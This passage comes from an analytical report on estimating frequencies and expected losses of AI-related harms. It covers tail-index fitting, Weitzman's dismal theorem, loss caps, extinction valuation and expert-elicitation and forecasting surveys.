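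The method could work for AI harms if someone recorded the losses from small incidents as carefully as researchers have recorded deaths from terrorism. Roughly a thousand attacks in the terrorism database killed at least ten people, so the sampling error in the tail index is small. The fit also relies on large attacks arising in much the same way as smaller ones, which seems reasonable for bombs of different sizes but is harder to defend for AI, where thousands of chatbot errors may reveal little about a model that escapes its developer's control. Clauset and Woodard found a heavier tail for international attacks alone, with an index of about 0.9, so combining different kinds of event can hide the most dangerous kind.

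### Cyber losses and the missing middle

Cyberattacks and software failures are probably the closest analogy, because they can harm many firms at once through a shared supplier. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 such events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The formula for the Pareto index gives about 0.5 for all 24 events and about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.3, for the ten that cost more than $10 billion. As with the epidemics, the index rises with the threshold, so a simple power law probably does not describe the whole list.

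The loss figures are also doubtful. Johansmeyer took many of them from popular articles about the worst computer viruses, and acknowledges that he often used his judgment to choose between conflicting figures. For a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he settled on $1 billion before adjusting for inflation. Also, 82% of the total loss fell between 1998 and 2004, which makes a constant rate implausible.

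In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) added smaller events to reach a usable sample. They had a language model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. Insurance payments are a poor measure of total damage, so the team ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims it had from each year. The four events known to have cost at least $1 billion all ranked in the top ten, although one was only seventh.

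A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the victim counts, so events with ten times as many victims were about 5.5 times rarer. Henderson and colleagues then used 10,000 bootstrap samples to extrapolate from the largest event in their data, a 2023 attack through flaws in the file-transfer program MOVEit.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
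| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

They assumed that an event like MOVEit costs $2 billion, so an event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion. They estimate that a loss of that size would occur about once in 200 years, and they consider this manageable for the insurance industry, which has already coped with natural disasters that large.

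The results are less reassuring for the expected loss, which is infinite if damage is proportional to the number of victims and has no cap. Each tenfold increase in size then raises the damage tenfold but makes events only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold size range contributes about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the range below. The expected loss could be finite if large events cost less per victim, because losses would then have a thinner tail than victim counts. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that large data breaches cost less per record, but they did not estimate this effect for their own events. Lognormal curves also fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly.

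Taking the inverse of an average return period also understates the average frequency. Suppose half the bootstrap samples give a return period of 20 years and the other half give 400 years. The average return period is 210 years, but the average frequency is 0.026 a year, or once in 38 years. Calculating an expected loss requires the average frequency. With standard deviations three times the mean, the difference could be large here.

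The five-year claims record may also be unrepresentative. Johansmeyer's list contains ten events above $10 billion between 2000 and 2017, far more than one every 28 years. Henderson and colleagues point out that most of those losses came before 2005. Security has improved since then, but AI models that can find software flaws could raise or lower the rate.

For AI outages and security failures, this study's most useful idea is to search for mid-sized events with several victims. Incident databases contain many small AI harms and the stress scenarios describe enormous ones, but there is little data on events in between. Borrowing a tail index from another hazard is a weak alternative. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. For losses above $1 billion, a tail index between 0.6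 and 1.5 is consistent with any mean from $3 billion upwards.

### When nobody knows which systems are risky

A heavy tail does not require any single AI system to have one. Suppose an insurer covers many systems, and the losses from each follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The average loss differs from system to system, but the insurer cannot tell which systems are the costly ones. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Loss Frequencies from Mixtures of Negative Binomial and Poisson Counts*, work through such a case. Let r be one divided by a system's average loss, and suppose that r itself follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. For a known r, the chance that a loss exceeds y is e^(−ry). Averaging this over all values of r gives

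∫₀^∞ e^(−ry) × θe^(−θr) dr = θ/(θ + y).

For large y, the probability of a loss greater than y falls as 1/y, so the tail index is 1 and the average loss across all systems is infinite. The largest losses come from the few systems with a very small r, whose individual average losses are very large.

The number of losses can become heavy-tailed in the same way. In another example from Dai and colleagues, each policyholder's number of claims follows a thin-tailed distribution, but the average number depends on how many employees the policyholder has. If these averages follow a power law with an index of 1, the chance that a randomly chosen policyholder makes at least x claims is 1/(x + 1). If the insurer doesn't know how many employees a policyholder has, the expected number of claims is therefore infinite.

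Only some kinds of uncertainty have this effect. Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, derive the exact condition for a broad family of such mixtures. Losses follow a power law only if the average losses of the different systems have a tail at least as heavy as some power law. If the average losses, rather than r, were exponentially distributed, this condition would not be met, although the introduction to their article gives that version of the example. The gamma distribution for the event rate in the invented example does not meet the equivalent condition for frequencies either, so not knowing whether the rate is 0.11 or 1.11 makes the number of events harder to predict but does not give it a heavy tail.

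Uncertainty about one shared quantity also shrinks with data. Suppose the amounts by which AI losses exceed $1 billion follow a single exponential distribution with an unknown mean, and the analyst uses a prior that adds almost no information. After one event, the distribution for the next loss has a tail index of 1. After two events the index is 2, and after ten it is 10, which is a thin tail for most purposes. But if the systems differ, the heavy tail remains however many losses the insurer records, until the insurer can tell the systems apart, for example by separating chatbots that only answer questions from agents that can move money.

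Loss data alone may not reveal where a heavy tail comes from. Powers and Xu show that an analyst can infer the spread of risk levels across systems from the losses if the shape of each system's loss distribution is known. If the shape is unknown, different combinations of shape and spread can produce the same overall distribution of losses. An insurer's records could then look the same whether the losses came from a few very dangerous systems or from many similar systems with very erratic losses. Withdrawing the most dangerous systems would greatly reduce the expected loss in the first case but hardly change it in the second.

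## When the expected loss has no finite value

In the invented example, ten losses gave an estimated tail index of 1.3, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 2.0. To get a single expected loss, an analyst has to average the expected loss over the possible values of the index. Without a loss cap, this average is infinite if there is any chance that the index is 1 or less. It can also be infinite when every possible value is above 1 and therefore gives a finite mean.

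### Averaging over an uncertain tail index

Suppose an analyst considers every tail index α between a lower limit a and 2 equally likely. Integrating the Pareto mean, m × α/(α − 1) for a minimum loss m, over that range and dividing by the width of the range gives

average mean severity = m × [1 + ln(1/(a − 1)) / (2 − a)].

The result is 3.6 times m if a is 1.1, 5.7 times m if a is 1.01, and 7.9 times m if a is 1.001. It is infinite if the range starts at 1, even though the true index then has only a 0.1% chance of lying between 1 and 1.001. No one could tell from a realistic record of losses whether the index lies in that interval.

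More data would make values of α near 1 less likely without ruling them out, so the average would stay infinite. It is finite only if the prior density falls to zero fast enough as α approaches 1. For example, if the density between 1 and 2 is proportional to α − 1, the average is 3m. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on the shape of the prior near α = 1, where there is almost no evidence.

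However, with this kind of infinity, mean severity under a cap on losses can rise very slowly as the cap increases. With a minimum loss of $1 billion and all indices between 1 and 2 equally likely, mean severity is $3.1 billion if no event can cost more than $100 billion. Raising the cap a thousandfold, to $100 trillion, increases the mean only to $4.0 billion.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind is the *dismal theorem* from climate economics, which Weitzman (2009) presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It applies to any hazard that could ruin the whole economy, and his list of comparable dangers includes pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

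The theorem is about future consumption, or what people have to live on after all damage, as a fraction of today's consumption. Its first premise is that the logarithm of this fraction follows a distribution, such as a bell curve, with an unknown spread. For climate change, the spread reflects how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases.

The second premise is that the data are limited to n observations. The prior density for the spread s is proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge that the spread is small.

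Third, averaging over the unknown spread therefore gives a predictive distribution with a fat tail, even if the tail would be thin for any known spread. If y is the size of the fall in the logarithm of consumption, the probability density for large y declines only as y^(−(n+k)).

The last premise is about *utility*, the measure of how well off people are. Weitzman uses a standard function in which an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) when consumption is C, and η is the degree of risk aversion. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

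A fall of y makes an extra dollar worth e^(ηy) times as much as today. The expected value of this factor is the integral of e^(ηy) times a probability density that falls as y^(−(n+k)). The exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the integral is infinite. One guaranteed unit of future consumption would then be worth more than any finite amount of consumption today.

If η is 2 and n + k is 10, the product begins to rise again at y = 5, when consumption is 0.7% of today's level. If n + k is 100, it begins to rise again only at y = 50, when the whole world's combined consumption would be far less than one cent a year. More data therefore move this turning point to ever more absurdly low levels of consumption but never remove it.

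In this model, the expected loss in dollars is finite because people cannot lose more than they have. The expected loss in welfare is infinite because the model sets no upper limit on the value of a person's last dollars.

### Objections to the fat tail

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that scientists estimate the climate's response using physics as well as sample data, and that physics may set an upper limit on the response. He uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to suggest a limit of around 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

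Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, adds that the prior is disputable. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, leads to an exponential prior for the spread, which gives the predictive distribution a thin tail. But Millner doubts that an upper limit on temperature solves the problem. If η is 1 or more and consumption reaches zero at some temperature below the limit, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected utility infinitely negative.

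In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) shows that the middle of a distribution reveals little about its tail. He fits a Pareto and a normal curve to the same two judgements, a 50% chance that doubling carbon dioxide causes at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance that it causes at least 4.5°C. The Pareto curve then gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the normal curve gives a chance of less than one in a million.

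Nordhaus also tried to measure the tail of economic disasters directly, using output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for ten-year declines, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. With an index of 4.2, disasters become about 18 times rarer each time the fraction of output that survives is halved.

The expected value of an extra dollar is infinite if η is at least as large as this index. Nordhaus's draft puts the threshold one higher because he confuses the exponent of the density with that of the cumulative curve. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range for η. The index for all the disasters is just above that range, which supports Nordhaus's conclusion that the tail is not fat enough to make the expected value infinite. The index for the deepest declines is within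 the range, though its standard error is 0.75. National data cannot include a collapse of the whole world economy, in which no country would be left to send aid.

### Objections to a utility function with no floor

Nordhaus's most intuitive objection is that, under Weitzman's utility function, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). People do not behave like this, and it is hard to argue that they should.

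Other economists argue that the theorem does not justify spending everything, even if the first extra dollar has infinite value. Suppose future consumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's. If η is 2 and people can save for the future with certainty, the best choice is to save about 3% of today's consumption, because the value of further savings falls quickly after the first cent.

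Millner replies that no climate policy guarantees a transfer to the future. If a policy makes disasters less likely but leaves the tail fat enough, expected utility remains infinitely negative however much is spent. The same could be true of AI safeguards that reduce the number of catastrophes without limiting their size.

Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat but caps the value of an extra dollar. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. Consumption is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming, and η is 2. The table gives the expected value of an extra dollar, relative to its value today, if that value stops rising at a given temperature.

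| Value stops rising at | Consumption left | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself. But as the limit rises, the thin-tailed value soon levels off at 13, while the fat-tailed value keeps growing.

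Weitzman's answer centers on that growth. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he agrees that the infinity is easy to replace with a finite number, but argues that this number depends on details of the limit that nobody can justify well.

Millner proposes a smoother utility function with a floor, in which risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does. With any such floor, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. The probability threshold depends on how low the floor is, so an analyst still has to decide how bad the worst outcome would be. Millner also shows that total utility across society can lack a floor even if each person's utility has one, provided that a few people are extremely risk-averse.

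### Loss caps in the invented example

For losses in dollars, the usual repair is a loss cap. In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, suppose that the tail index is equally likely to be 0.7, 1.1 or 1.5. Any event that would exceed the cap counts as a loss equal to the cap. For a cap of L billion dollars, mean severity in billions is

1 + (1 − L^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

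The table averages this over the three indices and multiplies the result by the observed rate of 0.4 events a year.

| Loss cap | Mean if α = 0.7 | Mean if α = 1.1 | Mean if α = 1.5 | Average mean | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $24.1 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $11.0 billion | $4.4 billion |
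| $100 trillion | $103 billion | $7.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $38 billion | $15 billion |

The cap has little effect if the index is 1.5. With the highest cap, the index of 0.7 accounts for 90% of the average, although it has only a one-in-three chance of being right. Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion adds almost $11 billion to the expected annual loss, all of it from events that would happen about once in 900 years.

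The ten invented losses from the previous section would reduce the probability that the index is 0.7 to about a tenth. Mean severity would still range from $4.5 billion with the lowest cap to about $16 billion with the highest.

An analyst must also specify whether the cap sets losses above $1 trillion to $1 trillion or excludes them as impossible. Excluding them shifts their probability to smaller losses and lowers mean severity from $11.0 billion to $8.2 billion.

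### What could justify a cap

Contracts set the clearest caps on losses. An insurer that sells policies with limits totalling $5 billion cannot owe more than that in claims, but others still bear the rest of the damage.

For society as a whole, one possible cap on the loss is the wealth exposed to the hazard. Fraud losses in a payment system, for example, cannot exceed the money that passes through it. Weitzman accepts that a fat tail matters much less when a hazard threatens only a small part of what people own. Exposed wealth is harder to limit when an AI system can copy itself or many industries use it. A wealth cap also has to include lost future income, since a long depression can cost more than the destruction of many buildings.

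The world's population is a firmer limit, and Cirillo and Taleb used it as the maximum for epidemics. At $10 million per life, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. With that cap, the expected annual loss in the invented example is about $106 billion, compared with $4.4 billion with a cap of $1 trillion.

Weitzman instead bases his limit on the value placed on survival. He assumes that people die below some minimum level of consumption, and derives that minimum from what they would pay to reduce the risk of death. If η is 2 and survival is valued at v times consumption per person, the minimum is 1/(1 + v) of today's consumption. He puts v at about 100 for an individual life, which gives a minimum of about 1%. For civilization as a whole he tries 1,000, which gives about 0.1%, but he doubts that anyone knows the right figure.

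### Valuing human extinction

All three justifications for capping the loss work less well for extinction. If the cap is total wealth, an event that destroyed all property but killed nobody would count as much as one that killed everyone. If the cap is the present population, extinction counts as only about 1% worse than an event that kills 99% of people, even though the survivors might rebuild and have descendants.

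If a life is valued at $10 million, each person would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Across 8 billion people that is $80 billion, which the world could afford. For a 1% chance, the same valuation gives $100,000 each, or $800 trillion in total, which the world could not pay. An expected loss can therefore exceed the most people could spend to prevent it.

Weitzman's utility function avoids this problem. If η is 2 and the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is q, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove it is

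qv / (1 + qv).

If v is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, the share is 83%, whereas multiplying q by v gives 500% of consumption. If v is 100 instead, the share is 33%. The share is always below 100%, but it depends heavily on v.

Society also has a limited amount to spend on all catastrophes together. Pindyck imagines 12 potential catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP to prevent it if it were the only one. Preventing all 12 would take 120% of GDP, so the amount worth spending on each must fall.

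These calculations leave open how to count people who would never be born. Millner points out that Weitzman's framework in effect measures an outcome by the average utility of those alive, which makes little sense when nobody is alive. Adding up everyone's utility instead makes extinction worse the more people would otherwise have lived. Millner prefers *critical-level utilitarianism*, which counts only the amount by which each life exceeds a fixed level of utility. If the average life has a utility of 10 and the critical level is 2, each lost life counts as 8. This reduces the weight of extinction, but someone still has to choose the critical level and how many future generations to include.

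Giving extinction its own line in the calculation is therefore clearer than letting a curve fitted to billion-dollar losses determine its probability. If extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, a chance of one in a million per year adds $80 billion to the expected annual loss, and a chance of one in 100 million adds $0.8 billion. Readers can then replace either the probability or the value with their own.

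### Whether an infinite result is an error

One view is that an infinite expected loss means the model is wrong. No real event can do infinite damage in dollars, and an infinite figure is useless for comparing options, because the expected loss stays infinite whether a safeguard cuts the event rate by half or by 1%. Millner similarly takes the theorem as a sign that economists have used a convenient utility function outside the range where it makes sense.

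Weitzman thinks the infinity reflects a real dependence of the decision on extremes about which there is little evidence. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who leaves those extremes out. He argues that if two equally credible experts disagree about whether a house needs full fire insurance, the owner should not simply toss a coin, because underinsuring the house would be a much worse mistake than overinsuring it.

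Both views are partly right, but an infinite mean is a poor test of whether extreme losses matter. When all tail indices between 1 and 2 were equally likely, the mean was infinite without a cap on losses, but raising the cap a thousandfold increased the capped mean by less than a third. With the three possible indices, the same change increased the capped mean sixfold.

Nordhaus suggests a more useful test. An engineer writing a building code could plan first for earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 or 10,000 years, and see whether the best code stops changing. An analyst can likewise raise the cap on losses and see whether the best policy stops changing.

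In the invented example, a safeguard that halved the event rate would prevent expected losses of $1.2 billion, $2.2 billion or $7.6 billion a year, depending on which of the three caps applies. If it costs $1 billion a year, it is worth buying under any of the caps, so there is no need to agree on one. If it costs $5 billion a year, it is worth buying only under the highest cap, so the decision depends on how likely losses above $1 trillion are.

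## Expert judgment as a source of frequencies and severities

Neither incident records nor tests include an AI-related loss above $1 trillion, so analysts often ask experts how likely one is. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The procedure is structured because people answer vague questions inconsistently and tend to be overconfident.

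### From a question to a range

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that two people looking back would agree on the answer. "The risk from AI" is too vague. "The number of AI-related events in 2027 that each cause at least $1 billion in damage" comes closer, although people could still disagree about what counts as AI-related. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, corrected an error in *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel, about a question that asked panellists to predict other people's later judgments rather than the event itself.

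Each expert then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, suppose an expert who has not seen that record gives a low of 0.1 events a year, a high of 1 and a best guess of 0.4, with 60% confidence. To compare experts, the analyst stretches every range to the same confidence level, such as 90%. The usual rule is to multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5, but here that would give a negative lower limit of −0.05 events a year. Raising the ratio between the best guess and each limit to the power of 1.5 instead keeps both limits positive. The low value is a quarter of the best guess, so the new one is 0.4 divided by 4^1.5, or 0.05. The high value is 2.5 times the best guess,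 so the new one is 0.4 × 2.5^1.5, or about 1.6.

A gamma distribution with a = 1.25 and b = 2.1 has roughly this range, so the expert's opinion carries as much weight as a record of 1.25 events in 2.1 years. Adding the real record of two events in five years gives a posterior mean of (1.25 + 2) / (2.1 + 5) = 0.46 events a year. Most AI specialists would already know about those two events, and if this expert did, the calculation counts them twice.

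For severity, it is better to ask experts how likely a loss is to exceed a threshold than to ask for the average loss, which few people can judge when the tail is heavy. The analyst might ask what share of events costing at least $1 billion would cost more than $10 billion. Hardly anyone could justify answering 5% rather than 8%, but with a Pareto distribution, 5% implies a tail index of 1.3 and a mean of $4.3 billion, while 8% implies an index of 1.1 and a mean of $11 billion.

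After answering once, the experts see one another's estimates and reasons, then revise their own in private. In a *Delphi* study, they usually exchange anonymous comments over several rounds. The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant that adds a moderated conversation to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement. The analyst then combines the final answers mathematically.

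*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried the protocol on one step of a cyberattack. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in creating malware with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task, half of it for the first estimate. Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of the seven for misreading the question. They confirmed the misreading in conversations after the workshop, but a practice question would have been safer, since removing answers after seeing them can bias the result.

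### Weighting experts by their performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, the four bands should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 questions.

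An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as that expert did. The table gives the scores for three invented experts.

| True answers in each band | Within the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 9, 2 | 17 of 20 | 0.83 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

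A second score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Narrowness varies much less between experts than calibration does, so the third expert could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Overconfidence on that scale is common in many fields. Researchers disagree about how much these weights improve on equal weights for new questions.

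For AI catastrophes, the harder problem is finding seed questions that test the relevant skill. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) forecast dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions resolved so far. The two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-run risks. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives little reason to weight worried forecasters more or less heavily than unworried ones.

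Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports asking many people more than it supports searching for a single best forecaster.

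### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited participants through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they approached directly or through referrals, 20% took part. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

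The study divided AI risks into 24 types, and each expert rated only those within their expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, the raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, *catastrophic*, meant harm such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

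Assuming organizations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

Saeri and colleagues present these figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and the people who judged each risk had chosen to specialize in it.

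To convert a 10% chance over five years into an event rate, we can assume that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate λ. The chance of at least one in five years is then 1 − e^(−5λ). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives

λ = −ln(0.9) / 5 = 0.021 per year.

If every such event costs $100 billion or more, the expected annual loss is at least 0.021 × $100 billion = $2.1 billion.

However, the experts judged total harm over five years rather than the chance of a single event. Rising unemployment could cause $100 billion of damage without any identifiable event. The event rate then has no clear meaning, but the lower bound on expected loss hardly changes. A 10% chance of losing at least $100 billion over five years means an expected loss of at least $2 billion a year.

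### Why the 24 answers cannot be added

Applying the same conversion to all 24 risks, with 10% for 18 of them and 5% for the other six, gives a total of 0.44 catastrophes a year. Disasters costing $100 billion would then be about as frequent as the billion-dollar events in the invented example, and the chance of at least one within five years would be 89%. The study did not ask the experts for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would turn out catastrophic, so neither the total nor the 89% is their estimate.

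The categories overlap. If a company racing its competitors released a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure. If all 24 answers referred to the same disasters, the total rate would be no higher than the largest single rate, 0.048 a year, which corresponds to a probability of 21.5%. The answers alone are not enough to determine where the total lies between 0.048 and 0.44 or more.

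The definition also mixes harms of different sizes. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A worldwide loss of privacy could qualify with no direct financial damage. An expert who had such a loss in mind would contribute to the 10% but not to an expected loss in dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different ones.

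Finally, $100 billion is the minimum loss for a catastrophic event, so the mean is higher. If losses above that minimum follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, their mean is $300 billion, and the 10% answer implies an expected loss of $6.3 billion a year. With an index of 1.1, it implies $23 billion a year. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where the level below catastrophic ends, and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

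### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

A narrower question avoids most of these problems. For a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median specialist estimate of 0.3%, which implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. The median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

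Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. In a later survey of a partly different mix of forecasters, the median risk estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%, rather than 1.5%. What people say they would believe if something happened can evidently differ from what they believe once it has.

Another set of forecasts could be compared with an experiment's result. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 forecasters predict how many participants in each group would complete all three core tasks.

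| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the true success rate with language models could be as high as about 13%, which is still below all three forecasts. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

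Forecasters therefore underestimated what AI could do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. An analyst cannot correct both errors by shifting every forecast in the same direction. The experiment also used less capable models than those available now, so it does not measure how much current models would help novices.

Estimating expected losses from an epidemic forecast also requires an estimate of severity. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85% gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That is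 14 times the threshold in the institute's survey, so using the threshold as the typical death toll would understate the expected harm by more than 90%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar median estimates, but with high uncertainty.

### What the forecasting panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

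The experts' figure corresponds to a rate of about 0.04 a year, but it is little help in estimating expected loss. At $10 million per life, the threshold of 50 deaths is by far the lower of the two, so the minimum expected loss is only about 0.04 × $500 million = $20 million a year. Both an accident on public transport and a global financial crash could meet the definition.

The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The table shows the median expert's probabilities. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which compares the experts' probabilities with somewhat higher estimates from AI models.

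| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Even the 2% figure implies an expected loss of more than $6 trillion a year, thousands of times the $1.2 billion first calculated for the invented example. It corresponds to about 0.0008 catastrophes a year, each killing at least 800 million people, with each life valued at $10 million.

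Specialists and generalists have disagreed most about such extremes. In the 2022 tournament, the median biosecurity specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.8%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. For human extinction from the same cause, their estimates were 1% and 0.01%.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, argues that probabilities of human extinction from AI are not based on any validated model or method. One of its authors advises the institute's panel and supports forecasting in general. The objection is strongest for outcomes in 2100, which nobody can check in time, and weaker for the panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. The median expert forecast for those losses in 2031 is $46 billion if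 AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Comparing these forecasts with the reported losses will eventually show how well the panel judges ordinary AI harms, but not how well it judges catastrophes.

### Combining 10% and 0.01%

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster next year at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%. The average of the two probabilities is 5%, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion. The main alternative is to average the *log-odds*, the logarithms of p/(1 − p). The experts' odds are 1/9 and 1/9,999, so the combined odds are

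√(1/9 × 1/9,999) ≈ 1/300,

or a probability of 0.33%. The expected loss is then $0.33 billion, a fifteenth of the first figure.

Averaging probabilities assumes that one of the experts is right and that the analyst has no idea which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the ordinary rules of probability give the 5%, and the combined expected loss is the average of the experts' expected losses. Averaging log-odds assumes that both experts are reading the same evidence with some error, and that each is as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor as to understate them by that factor. The best estimate is then midway between theirs on the log-odds scale.

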